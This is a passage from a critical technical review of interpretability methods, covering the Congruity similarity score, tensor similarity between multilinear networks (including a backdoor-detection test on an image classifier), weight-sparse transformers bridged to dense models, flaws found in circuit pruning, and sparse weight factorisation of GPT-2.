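Sun and Toneva need the norm limit to prove the triangle inequality, since a map that stretches vectors could magnify the error of the map before it. But the limit also makes the distance depend on scale. The toy network's activation $(a+b,\ a-b)$ has length 2, and its interpretation's state $(a,b)$ has length 1.41. A map with norm 0.71 recovers the state from the activation exactly. No allowed map from the state to the activation can have an error below $2 - 1.41 = 0.59$, so the distance is 0.59 even though each can be computed exactly from the other by a linear map.

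### The Congruity score

The algorithm, Congruity, takes two networks and a number of rounds $n$, and sets a count $s$ to 0. Each round has three steps.

1. Draw two variants of the first network, $h_1$ and $h_1^*$, and two of the second, $h_2$ and $h_2^*$. For a trained network, the researcher makes a variant by altering components outside the circuit, which should leave the interpretation unchanged.
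2. Record all their activations. If $h_1$ is at least as close to $h_1^*$ as to $h_2$, add 1 to $s$.
3. If $h_2$ is at least as close to $h_2^*$ as to $h_1$, add 1 to $s$.

After the last round, the algorithm returns

$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|.$$

Sun and Toneva explain in their slides that if two networks share an interpretation, suitable perturbations should make one look like the other. A network's own variant would then be no easier to recognise than the other network, and each comparison would be equally likely to go either way. With $n = 10$ there are 20 comparisons. If the networks are closer to their own variants in $s = 11$ of them, the score is $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$. If $s = 19$, the score is $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$.

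Even a perfect match rarely scores 1. If the comparisons were 20 independent coin flips, the score would average 0.82, but the two comparisons in each round are not quite independent because both use the distance between $h_1$ and $h_2$.

More importantly, the score depends on how much the variants differ. Suppose that each network's variants lie on a line, normally distributed around a centre, and that the two centres are 1 apart. With the centres fixed, the score over many rounds is 0.00 for a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.84 for a standard deviation of 1, and 1.00 for a standard deviation of 10. If the alterations change nothing, even a network compared with itself gets 0, because the algorithm counts every tie in favour of the network's own variant.

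Two networks can also get a high score when they are easy to tell apart. Suppose the first network's variants lie at distance 1 from a point, in perpendicular directions, so that any two are 1.41 apart. The second network's variants lie very close to that point. The first network is then always closer to the second than to its own variant, while the second is always closer to its own. Each round adds exactly 1 to $s$, so the score is 1 even though the two sets of variants do not overlap. Reporting the two rates separately would reveal this.

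### Sorting and counting

Sun and Toneva first tried the score on networks with known interpretations. They wrote six solutions to the permutation task with ten numbers. Four sort the list and then check it in different ways, such as testing whether even and odd numbers alternate. The other two use the fact that only ten values are possible, so a list without duplicates must be a permutation. One of these replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list, then looks for repeats.

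They compiled each solution into a transformer and trained 100 new transformers to implement it. The training objective required interchange interventions in the new network to have the same effects as in the compiled one. The new networks had 2 to 6 layers and widths from 32 to 2,048, and all solved the task with at least 96% accuracy.

Networks with the same solution had high scores. The average among the four sorting solutions was 0.43, and the average between sorting and counting was 0.01. Sun and Toneva suggest that the score might therefore work as a graded measure, with related algorithms scoring in between. The 0.43 averages a four-by-four block of scores. If the block includes each solution's comparison with itself, and those scores were close to 1, the average between different sorting solutions would be about 0.24.

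This is good evidence that the score can distinguish algorithms that a comparison of outputs cannot. But the conditions were favourable, because the training pushed each program's variables into the networks, and the variants differed in size and in every weight. Only someone who already has the program can sample variants this way.

### Pretrained language models

The second experiment used indirect object identification, the name-completion task that Sutter and colleagues also used. Earlier circuit studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium use the same circuit, and that Pythia models of all sizes use a different one. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by running it on a sentence and replacing the outputs of attention heads outside the circuit with the outputs from the same sentence with the names swapped. They then measured distances over 200 sentences.

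The average score between the two families was 0.13, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Assuming that networks were closer to their own variants at least half the time, these scores mean they were closer in about 94% of comparisons between families, and in 64% and 54% of comparisons within them. This pattern matches the earlier circuit studies. The exceptions were the raised scores between Pythia-160M and GPT-2 medium and between Pythia-410M and GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva cannot explain these, but mention that the heads that copy names may be similar.

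The families also differ in training data and tokenizers, and either could make their activations differ even if the algorithm is the same. A task that both families solve in the same way would be a useful control, because a high score between them on that task would show that the score doesn't just measure whether two networks belong to the same family.

Two hundred sentences may also be too few. Joining the 12 layers of GPT-2 small, each 768 wide, gives 9,216 coordinates, while 200 short sentences contain a few thousand tokens at most, so ordinary least squares would fit any target exactly. The distances therefore depend heavily on the norm limit, or on whatever penalty or held-out data the regression uses. But a shortage of data would not by itself explain why scores were so much lower between families.

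In the third experiment, Sun and Toneva compared two tasks within GPT-2: naming a word's part of speech after a few examples, such as "tree:noun", and ordinary next-token prediction on 100 sentences of web text. They found a circuit of ten attention heads that mattered for the first task and compared it with the model's last-token activations on the second. The score was 0.48 over all tokens, about the same for articles and prepositions, and significantly higher for closing brackets or quotation marks and for sentence-ending punctuation. They had expected this because predicting these tokens seems to need mostly syntax.

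These results are harder to interpret. The theory behind the score assumes that both networks perform the same task and produce nearly the same outputs, but these networks do neither. The control score of 0.48 is higher than the 0.43 among the sorting solutions, so scores from different experiments are not comparable. Sun and Toneva also note that a very simple transformer can predict closing brackets by looking back for the opening one, which doesn't obviously involve parts of speech.

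### What the bounds guarantee

Sun and Toneva also prove bounds relating $d_{\mathrm{repr}}$ to the distance between interpretations. Each network $i$ has a circuit for a shared task and an interpretation of that circuit. The bounds use the following assumptions.

- A chain of $L_i$ layers summarises each circuit. For every layer's activation $v_k$ and the network's output $h_i$, there are linear maps $A_k$ and $B_k$ with norm at most 1 such that $\lVert A_k v_k - h_i\rVert < \delta_i$ and $\lVert B_k h_i - v_k\rVert < \delta_i$.
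- The two networks' outputs differ by less than $\Delta$.
- The distance between implementations is $d(F,G) = \lVert \Phi F - \Phi G\rVert$, where $\Phi$ is a fixed function of a circuit's activations.
- Some function $\Psi$ of the chain's activations approximates $\Phi$ with an error below $\omega$. $\Psi$ never increases distances, and its values for two networks differ by at most $d_{\mathrm{repr}}$.
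- For the upper bound, at least one implementation of the second interpretation, on the first network's architecture, has a chain that meets the first condition with $\delta_1$.
- For the lower bound, a change in a circuit changes the chain's activations by at most a factor $\mathrm{Lip}(\rho_1)$ times as much.

With $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ as the compressions of the two interpretations, both on the first network's architecture, the upper bound is

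$$d_{\mathrm{interp}} \le \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + 2\omega + d_{\mathrm{repr}} + \delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta.$$

In words, if the activations are close, the interpretations are too, apart from compression and approximation errors. The lower bound applies to interpretations that are within $\varepsilon$ of each other:

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{d_{\mathrm{repr}} - (\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta)}{\mathrm{Lip}(\rho_1) + 1}.$$

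So very different activations should rule out equivalent interpretations.

High compression makes the upper bound weak. If $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are both 5, the bound is at least 10 even when the activations match perfectly. (The proof works with only the larger of the two, which would lower this minimum to 5.) An interpretation that leaves out most of the computation will usually have a high $\kappa$, because its implementations can differ in everything it leaves out.

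The $\delta$ terms are large when activations lack the required linear structure. The first assumption requires a lot of this structure because $B_k$ has to predict every layer's activation from the output alone. In the permutation task, two lists with the same answer get the same prediction, so the worst-case error is at least half the distance between their activations. A layer that holds the sorted list will therefore have a large $\delta$.

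The same assumption makes the lower bound empty. One can translate from the first network to the second by going through the outputs. $A_k$ turns an activation of the first network into its output with an error of at most $\delta_1$. The second network's output differs from that by at most $\Delta$, and $B_k$ turns it into the second network's activation with a further error of at most $\delta_2$. Sun and Toneva prove this as a lemma:

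$$d_{\mathrm{repr}} \le \delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta.$$

The numerator of the lower bound is thus never positive, so the bound can't rule anything out. In the upper bound, $d_{\mathrm{repr}}$ is never larger than the error terms beside it.

A further result concerns the probability $p$ that a network is closer to its own variant than to the other network. It states that for any $\varepsilon > 0$,

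$$p \ge 1 - P[d_{\mathrm{repr}}(h_1,h_1^*) > \kappa_1 + \varepsilon] - P[d_{\mathrm{repr}}(h_1,h_2) < d_{\mathrm{interp}} - \varepsilon].$$

This result cannot hold as written. A very large $\varepsilon$ makes both probabilities zero, which would give $p = 1$ for every pair, even two networks with the same set of implementations, for which $p$ is one half. The argument works if $\kappa_1 + \varepsilon < d_{\mathrm{interp}} - \varepsilon$, that is, if the two interpretations are further apart than the most distant implementations of the first. The corrected result is reasonable but applies only to clearly separated interpretations, so the main evidence for Congruity is experimental.

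### Choosing what to alter

Making variants requires some knowledge of the circuit, and finding the smallest circuit is computationally intractable. Sun and Toneva reply that the method only needs individual components that don't affect the behaviour, which existing patching methods find with little compute. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because two attention heads may substitute for each other. Removing either one then changes nothing, but removing both breaks the behaviour, so a researcher who tests heads one at a time would label both as unused. Measuring how well each variant still performs the task would catch many such mistakes.

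Mistakes in the other direction are harder to notice. If the researcher finds only a few unused components, the variants will be nearly identical and the score will tend towards 0, as in the example with a standard deviation of 0.1. Accidentally altering important components spreads the variants out and tends to raise the score. Repeating the test with half of the unused components would show how sensitive a particular result is to the number altered.

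The choice of alterations also determines what the score measures. Sun and Toneva say that the level of detail depends entirely on this choice. The four sorting solutions count as four interpretations when every permitted alteration preserves each check of the sorted list, but they would count as one if the alterations could also replace one check with another.

In principle, some intervention can turn any implementation into any other, because replacing the whole computation counts as an intervention. Swapping the outputs of unused heads reaches only a small part of that set, since it leaves the circuit itself unchanged. Sun and Toneva give a formula for how many samples one needs to estimate $\kappa$. If $C$ small balls cover the set of implementations and a random alteration lands in each with probability at least $p_{\min}$, then

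$$m \ge \frac{\ln C - \ln \delta}{p_{\min}}$$

samples are enough with probability $1-\delta$. For 1,000 balls, a $p_{\min}$ of 0.001 and 95% confidence, that is about 9,900 variants, far more than ten. If the alterations never reach some part of the set, $p_{\min}$ is 0 and no number of samples is guaranteed to be enough. Congruity doesn't need $\kappa$ itself, but its comparisons use the same samples.

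### Comparing weights instead of activations

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, avoid both sampling and linear regression by computing a similarity directly from the weights. Their measure, tensor similarity, works only for networks built from multiplications and additions. The basic unit is the bilinear layer. Leaving out constants, it computes

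$$f(x) = D\big((Lx)\odot(Rx)\big),$$

where $L$, $R$ and $D$ are weight matrices and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Each output is a weighted sum of products of two inputs, and the weights of all these products form a table called a tensor. Deeper networks multiply more inputs together and have larger tensors, but the method can compare them layer by layer without writing them out.

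Different weights can give the same function. Swapping $L$ and $R$ changes nothing, for example, so the method averages over the order of the inputs. The similarity of two networks $f$ and $g$ is then a cosine, which equals

$$\frac{E[f(x)\cdot g(x)]}{\sqrt{E\lVert f(x)\rVert^2\; E\lVert g(x)\rVert^2}},$$

where $E$ is the average over inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution. A formula gives these averages exactly from the weights, so no data is necessary. The similarity is 1 if and only if one function is a positive multiple of the other.

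Having a high tensor similarity is different from sharing an interpretation. A bilinear layer can compute $ab$ by multiplying $a$ and $b$, or by subtracting $(a-b)^2$ from $(a+b)^2$ and dividing by four. The tensor similarity between these two versions is 1, although their hidden units hold different quantities. Conversely, the functions $ab$ and $ab + a^2 - 1$ agree whenever $a$ and $b$ are $-1$ or $+1$, but their similarity is only 0.58 because they differ on other inputs. Applying the measure to each part of a network separately would reveal more about the steps of the computation, and Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues name such comparisons as the next task.

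Sensitivity to unusual inputs is useful for finding backdoors, which are behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a network on photographs of house numbers, then continued training after adding a small black diamond to 10% of the images and labelling those images "9". The network then answered "9" for 96% of images with the diamond, while its accuracy on clean test images was 81%. They measured how well each similarity measure separated the versions of the network before and after this training, by subtracting the average similarity between the two groups from the average within them. Comparing outputs on clean images gave 0.09, and comparing the raw weights gave 0.15. Tensor similarity gave 0.24, or 0.43 for the part of the tensor that produces the answer "9". Comparing outputs on images with the diamond gave 0.62, but that requires already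 knowing the trigger.

In a two-layer language model, tensor similarity divided training into distinct phases, while other measures separated only the earliest versions of the model from the rest. This result is less conclusive than the backdoor test because there is no independent record of when the model's way of computing changed.

Tensor similarity does not apply to most current networks, because they contain operations, such as softmax, that do not reduce to multiplication and addition. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues argue that multilinear networks can perform comparably and are useful for testing interpretability methods in any case. Their main experiments all compare versions of a network from a single training run. Separately trained networks would be a harder test, because their weights may have nothing in common even when they compute the same function, and tensor similarity is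 designed to ignore such differences.

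## Training a sparse network to stand in for a dense one

The comparisons so far start from two finished systems. Researchers can also train the second system to match the first, and restrict it so that people can follow its steps. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a sparse transformer whose activations translate into those of an existing dense one and back. Most of the paper is about sparse transformers on their own, with only a short part about dense ones. In the abstract of the ICML 2026 version, Gao and colleagues still call the results on dense ones preliminary.

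### Why the second network is sparse

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to every coordinate of the residual stream, so tracing where a value comes from soon involves the whole network. To limit these connections, Gao and colleagues train transformers to predict Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. They gradually reduce the number of weights they keep over the first half of training, and in their sparsest models only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They also keep only about a quarter of the activations at each point inside a block.

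To find the circuit for a task, they prune the model by freezing as many nodes as possible at their average activations while keeping the loss on the task low. A node is a neuron or a single coordinate, which they call a channel.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and 12 nodes with 9 connections are enough to do it. A neuron in the first MLP layer, the quote detector, is positive on an opening quote of either kind. Another neuron, the quote type classifier, is positive on a double quote and negative on a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the quote detector to find the opening quote, then copies the quote type to the end of the string.

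### The encoder and the decoder

A bridge consists of an encoder, which maps dense activations to sparse ones, and a decoder, which maps them back. There is one before each attention block and each MLP block, so a four-layer model has eight. Leaving out constants, the bridge before block $i$ computes

$$f_i(h_i^d) = \mathrm{AbsTopK}(h_i^d E_i), \qquad g_i(h_i^s) = h_i^s G_i,$$

where $h_i^d$ and $h_i^s$ are the dense and sparse residual streams at that point, and $E_i$ and $G_i$ are matrices.

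The decoder is linear, but the encoder is nonlinear because AbsTopK keeps only the $k$ coordinates with the largest absolute values and sets the others to zero. This nonlinearity helps when the sparse network is wider than the dense one. Suppose the dense network has two coordinates and stores three concepts as directions 120° apart, while the sparse network gives each concept its own coordinate. Only one concept is active at a time, with a strength $c$ that is as often negative as positive. When the first concept is active, projecting the dense activation onto the three directions gives $(c, -c/2, -c/2)$. AbsTopK with $k = 1$ turns this into $(c, 0, 0)$, which is exactly the sparse state. The best linear map has an R² of only 0.67, because its outputs lie in a plane while the sparse states span three dimensions.

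The same step can also compute something that the dense network has not computed. Take the toy network with activation $(a+b,\ a-b)$, and let the encoder's linear part produce two coordinates, the constant 1 and $a+b$. With $k=1$, AbsTopK keeps $a+b$ when $a=b$, because its absolute value is then 2, and keeps the constant when $a \neq b$. The constant's coordinate is then 1 if $a$ and $b$ differ and 0 if they are equal, which determines the product $ab$. No linear map can recover this product from the toy network's activation. A good encoder score is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than a good linear fit, and it would help to report the score of a purely linear encoder alongside it.

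Gao and colleagues liken a bridge to a sparse autoencoder whose features are the coordinates of the sparse network's residual stream. An ordinary sparse autoencoder lists the features at one layer but doesn't explain how the network computes them from earlier ones. With a bridge, the sparse network's weights provide that explanation, but it may not hold for the dense network.

### The three bridge losses

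Training changes the sparse network and the bridges together, while the dense network stays fixed. Besides the usual next-token loss, there are three losses for the bridges. One penalises translation errors in both directions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NMSE}} = \sum_i \Big[\mathrm{NMSE}\big(f_i(h_i^d),\ h_i^s\big) + \mathrm{NMSE}\big(g_i(h_i^s),\ h_i^d\big)\Big],$$

where NMSE is the normalised mean squared error. This is direct matching, except that the encoder's target can move, because training also changes the sparse activations. The decoder's term prevents the sparse network from simply dropping whatever is hard to translate, since the dense activation has to be recoverable from the sparse one.

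For the other two losses, let $S_i$ be the rest of the sparse network from block $i$ onwards, including its output head, and $D_i$ the same part of the dense network. With $y^d$ as the dense network's output, they are

$$\mathcal{L}_{d\to s} = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(y^d,\ S_i(f_i(h_i^d))\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{s\to d} = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(y^d,\ D_i(g_i(h_i^s))\big).$$

In $\mathcal{L}_{d\to s}$, the dense network runs up to block $i$ and the sparse network runs the remaining blocks, while $\mathcal{L}_{s\to d}$ reverses these roles. Both losses use the KL divergence from the dense network's output probabilities, so they reward agreement with the dense network even where it is wrong about the next token.

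### Why one switch at a time

Each block can run in either network, so $L$ blocks allow $2^L$ mixtures, and Gao and colleagues would ideally train on all of them. With eight blocks there are 256 mixtures, of which two use one network throughout, 14 switch networks once, and 240 switch more than once. The two KL losses cover only passes that switch once, which Gao and colleagues describe as a first-order approximation to the full set.

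The approximation works if each switch causes only a small error. Let $e_i$ and $e_j$ be the errors from switching before blocks $i$ and $j$, and let $J_i$ and $J_j$ measure how strongly the final logits respond to a small change at each point. The total change in the logits is then

$$\Delta \approx J_i e_i + J_j e_j,$$

plus terms that contain products of errors, which are smaller still. Training on single switches reduces each of the two main terms by itself. This assumes that the logits respond about equally whichever network runs the remaining blocks, as they should if the two networks correspond.

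Even so, the errors can accumulate. KL divergence grows with the square of a small change in the logits, so two equal errors that each cause a divergence of 0.01 cause 0.04 together if they point in the same direction. AbsTopK can also magnify a small error by changing which coordinates it keeps. Replacing one middle block of the dense network with its sparse counterpart requires two switches, into the sparse network and out again. Training leaves out these mixtures, which would show most directly whether two matching blocks do the same job.

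### Steering the dense network through a sparse channel

Gao and colleagues then tested whether a change to one channel of the sparse network, translated through the bridge, changes the dense network's behaviour as expected. They used one four-layer dense model and two four-layer sparse models, each with its own bridges to the dense model. They pruned each sparse model to find the circuit for a task. They then chose a channel by hand from this circuit that seemed to be important when ablated and to represent a relevant feature.

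For the string task, they chose a quote-type classifier channel at the input to the last attention block. The prompt contained a double-quoted string, and they moved the channel towards its value for a single-quoted string.

In the other task, the model should continue "while True" with a colon and "return True" with a new line. The chosen channel, at the input to the last MLP block, is strongly negative throughout lines that begin with "if", "while" or "except". The researchers used a prompt ending in "return True" and moved the channel towards its value for "while True".

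Translating such a change requires a correction for scale. The bridges translate the residual stream itself, but the chosen channels belong to the copy that a block reads after RMSNorm has rescaled it. Let $r_s$ and $r_d$ be the typical root mean squares of the sparse and dense streams, averaged over a reference dataset. A change of 1 in the sparse network's rescaled copy corresponds to a change of $r_s$ in its stream. The decoder turns this into a change in the dense stream, and dividing by $r_d$ gives the change in the dense network's rescaled copy. At token $t$, the intervention therefore adds

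$$\Delta_t = \alpha\, \frac{r_s}{r_d}\,(u'_t - u_t)\, G_c$$

to what the dense block reads. Here $u_t$ is the channel's value on the actual prompt, $u'_t$ its value on the other prompt, and $G_c$ the decoder's row for that channel. The steering strength $\alpha$ runs from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which makes the full replacement.

This is the earlier rule for writing a variable through the reverse map, applied to a single coordinate. It changes only the copy that one block reads, so it can affect the output only through that block. AbsTopK is not involved, because the change goes through the decoder.

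As the steering strength increased, the dense model's probability of a single quote rose steeply. In the other task, its probability of a colon rose less steeply. Gao and colleagues call the editing at least partially successful in both cases. (The figure's caption reverses the direction of the second intervention, contradicting the main text and the plot's axis.) Both plots use logarithmic scales, so a rise from 0.001 to 0.01 looks as large as one from 0.1 to 1.

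Each plot in the published figure also has a mark labelled "random", which neither the caption nor the text explains. It could show the result of guessing or of a random change to the activation. If it shows guessing, the experiment has no control intervention.

Two controls would be easy to add. The first would move the dense activation the same distance along the decoder's row for an unrelated channel, which should have little effect. The second would move it along the average difference between the dense model's activations for single-quoted and double-quoted strings. If the second works equally well, the sparse network wasn't needed to find the direction, although it might still help explain what the dense network does with it.

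### How much of the agreement is built in

A good fit between these two networks is weaker evidence than the same fit between networks trained separately, because all three bridge losses reward it. Low translation errors and good stitched outputs on held-out text mainly show that the training worked and generalised.

The steering results are partly built in as well. For a single-quoted string, $\mathcal{L}_{s\to d}$ trains the decoder to produce an activation from which the dense network predicts a single quote, and for a double-quoted string it does the same with a double quote. Let $h$ and $h'$ be the sparse activations for the double-quoted and single-quoted versions. Because the decoder is linear, the difference between their translations is a sum over channels:

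$$h'G - hG = \sum_c (h'_c - h_c)\, G_c.$$

Because the training succeeded, adding the whole sum to the activation should change the dense network's answer. But the training doesn't guarantee that one term has much of this effect by itself, least of all the term for a channel that a person chose because its meaning seemed clear. The effect of that single term is therefore the informative part of the result.

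The decoder might produce activations that the dense network never computes, as in task loss matching, because $\mathcal{L}_{s\to d}$ trains it on the dense network's output. This is less likely than it was for the image classifiers. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NMSE}}$ pulls translated activations towards the real ones, although how strongly depends on the relative weights of the losses. The target is also a probability for each of 2,048 tokens at every position, so a map can't succeed just by sorting a few clusters into ten classes. However, the sparse network can adapt to whatever the encoder gives it, whereas ordinary stitching keeps both networks fixed.

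Tests that the training did not cover would be more informative:

- **Several switches.** Replacing single blocks of the dense network with their sparse counterparts would test whether the two networks match step by step.
- **The rest of the circuit.** In the string task, suppressing the quote detector should make the dense network lose track of which quote opened the string. Swapping each channel of the circuit across many prompts would give an interchange intervention accuracy, instead of two examples.
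- **Another sparse network.** If two sparse networks trained to match the same dense one have different circuits for the same task, matching the dense network does not determine the circuit. Gao and colleagues had two such networks but used them for different tasks.
- **An untrained dense network.** If a sparse network can match an untrained dense one equally well, the training can produce agreement with almost anything.

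A result about nested brackets shows how a test could be more independent. One sparse model, trained without bridges, computes how many brackets to close by averaging an open-bracket signal over all preceding tokens. Gao and colleagues inferred that a long list would dilute this average and cause the model to close too few brackets, which it did. Dense models of similar capability made the same mistake, although nobody had trained the sparse model to match them.

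This suggests that the dense models also take an average, but long lists may be difficult for other reasons. Losses on individual tokens are about as strongly correlated between sparse and dense models as between two dense models with different seeds, so we should expect some shared mistakes.

### When pruning finds the wrong circuit

The steering experiments depend on pruning to suggest a channel, and a replication in February 2026 found serious problems with pruning. The replication used sparse transformers trained on simple stories. It confirmed that their pruned circuits look interpretable and are usually smaller than those of dense models, but several tests suggested that the circuits often work differently from the full model.

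In one test, the circuit had to do a nonsense task, predicting "is" instead of "he" after a phrase that names a man, and "when" instead of "she" after one that names a woman. The model had no reason to learn this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. That is still very small, though the real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes.

Another test used phrases such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him", referring to the person named first. In the data used for pruning, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could also predict the right pronoun by using the opposite of the second person's gender. Of 100 pruning runs with different random seeds, 77 reached the target loss. When both people had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the 77 circuits almost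 always predicted the wrong pronoun. These circuits apparently used the second name, while the full model mostly used the first.

Individual nodes also changed roles after pruning. In one circuit, an attention head that focuses on the name in the full model instead spread its attention evenly over all tokens. The circuit still worked because the values the head copied were close to zero everywhere except on names.

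The replication fixed pruned nodes at zero. Gao and colleagues instead freeze them at their average values, which might give more faithful circuits. The replication tested pruning but not bridges, so it doesn't directly undermine the steering results. If pruning had picked out an irrelevant channel, steering with it would probably have had little effect on the dense network. But successful steering with one channel doesn't confirm the rest of the circuit it came from.

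Gao and colleagues checked that removing a circuit's nodes from the full model badly harms its performance on the task. They consider this insufficient, and say that full confidence would require some version of causal scrubbing, which swaps activations that the interpretation treats as equivalent and replaces supposedly irrelevant ones with values from other inputs. Neither change should harm performance. Their circuits do not fully pass this test, and even replacing irrelevant nodes with values from other inputs was much harder than freezing them at their averages.

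### Cost and later bridges

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable capability, partly because GPUs multiply dense blocks of numbers far more efficiently than scattered ones. Gao and colleagues also found it difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and Barez and colleagues still list both problems as unsolved. Even in small circuits, a concept is sometimes spread over several nodes, and some nodes carry information in how strongly they activate, so a complete explanation would have to account for activation strength.

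They therefore consider it infeasible to interpret a whole frontier model this way. They suggest instead training a bridged sparse model on a narrow but important range of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal. This would reduce the compute needed for the sparse network, but its agreement with the dense one would be untested on all other inputs. In announcing the paper, they say their main hope is to produce a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, rather than to explain existing dense models.

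A later bridged model, *ss_bridges_d1024_f0.015625*, is publicly available. It is a sparse transformer with two layers and a width of 1,024, and bridges connect it to a small dense model. It was trained with Gao and colleagues' procedure on 3 billion tokens of simple stories, and about 1 in 64 of its weights is nonzero. Because the model is small, tests with several switches or several random seeds should take little compute.

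### Factoring the dense network's own weights

It may be possible to get sparse, readable units without training a second network. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a weight matrix $W$ of a trained dense network with the product of two sparse matrices, $W \approx AB$. Each coordinate between $A$ and $B$ is a unit that reads the input through a column of $A$ and writes to the output through a row of $B$:

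$$hAB = \sum_i (h A_{:,i})\, B_{i,:}.$$

For example, suppose a layer adds its four inputs and sends the sum to all four outputs. $W$ then has 16 nonzero entries, but $A$ and $B$ need only four each, and the single unit between them holds the sum.

To find the factors, Yan and colleagues minimise the average of $\lVert hW - hAB \rVert^2$ over a sample of activations, with a limit on the total number of nonzero entries in $A$ and $B$. A variant approximates $W$ directly, without using data. It comes closer to the original weights, but it preserves the model's behaviour less well when the factors are very sparse.

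Each unit's value, $hA_{:,i}$, is by definition a linear function of the dense activation, so there is no need to assume linear recoverability. There is also no need to fit a translation map, because the input and output of each replaced matrix keep their original coordinates.

Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small with sparse factors, leaving 26.8 million nonzero weights. Errors accumulated over the layers, and the loss was 3.90. Fine-tuning the nonzero values lowered it to 3.44. For comparison, they used Gao and colleagues' method to train a network with about as many nonzero weights from scratch, and its loss was 3.45. The factored network needed less than 1% as many tokens. On two of four tasks, the two approaches gave circuits of broadly similar quality. On the other two, removing the factored network's circuits hurt its performance, while removing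 those of the network trained from scratch did little or no harm.

However, the fine-tuning trains the sparse network to predict the next token, not to match the dense network, so its activations may drift from the dense network's even as its loss improves. Someone who wants to explain the dense network would have to compare the two again, for instance by swapping single blocks between them.

The units are also much less sparse than those in Gao and colleagues' models. In one GPT-2 experiment, each MLP output matrix had about 767 units. Yan and colleagues tested a setting in which the factors have half as many nonzero entries as the original matrix. If that setting is used here, each unit has roughly 1,500 connections on average. The two neurons and two attention channels in the string circuit have 41 connections in total.

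Exact factorisations into dense matrices needed more connections to reach the same performance, and Yan and colleagues take this as evidence that sparsity matters. The higher number of connections is partly by construction, because every unit in a dense factorisation connects to all 3,840 input and output coordinates.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* suggests that dense models could also be explained weight by weight once researchers find an interpretable basis for their weights. These factors might provide one, but so far there is little evidence that people can interpret them. In a circuit for comparing numbers, Yan and colleagues examined six of the most important units and could connect four of them with numbers, quantities or measurements.

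The factors are not unique either, because a different sample of activations, starting point or limit on nonzero entries can produce different units for the same matrix. Yan and colleagues therefore treat their circuits as specific to the task and the procedure. They also tested the method on a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, but replaced only one of its matrices, so it is unclear how quickly errors would accumulate in a model of that size if more were replaced.
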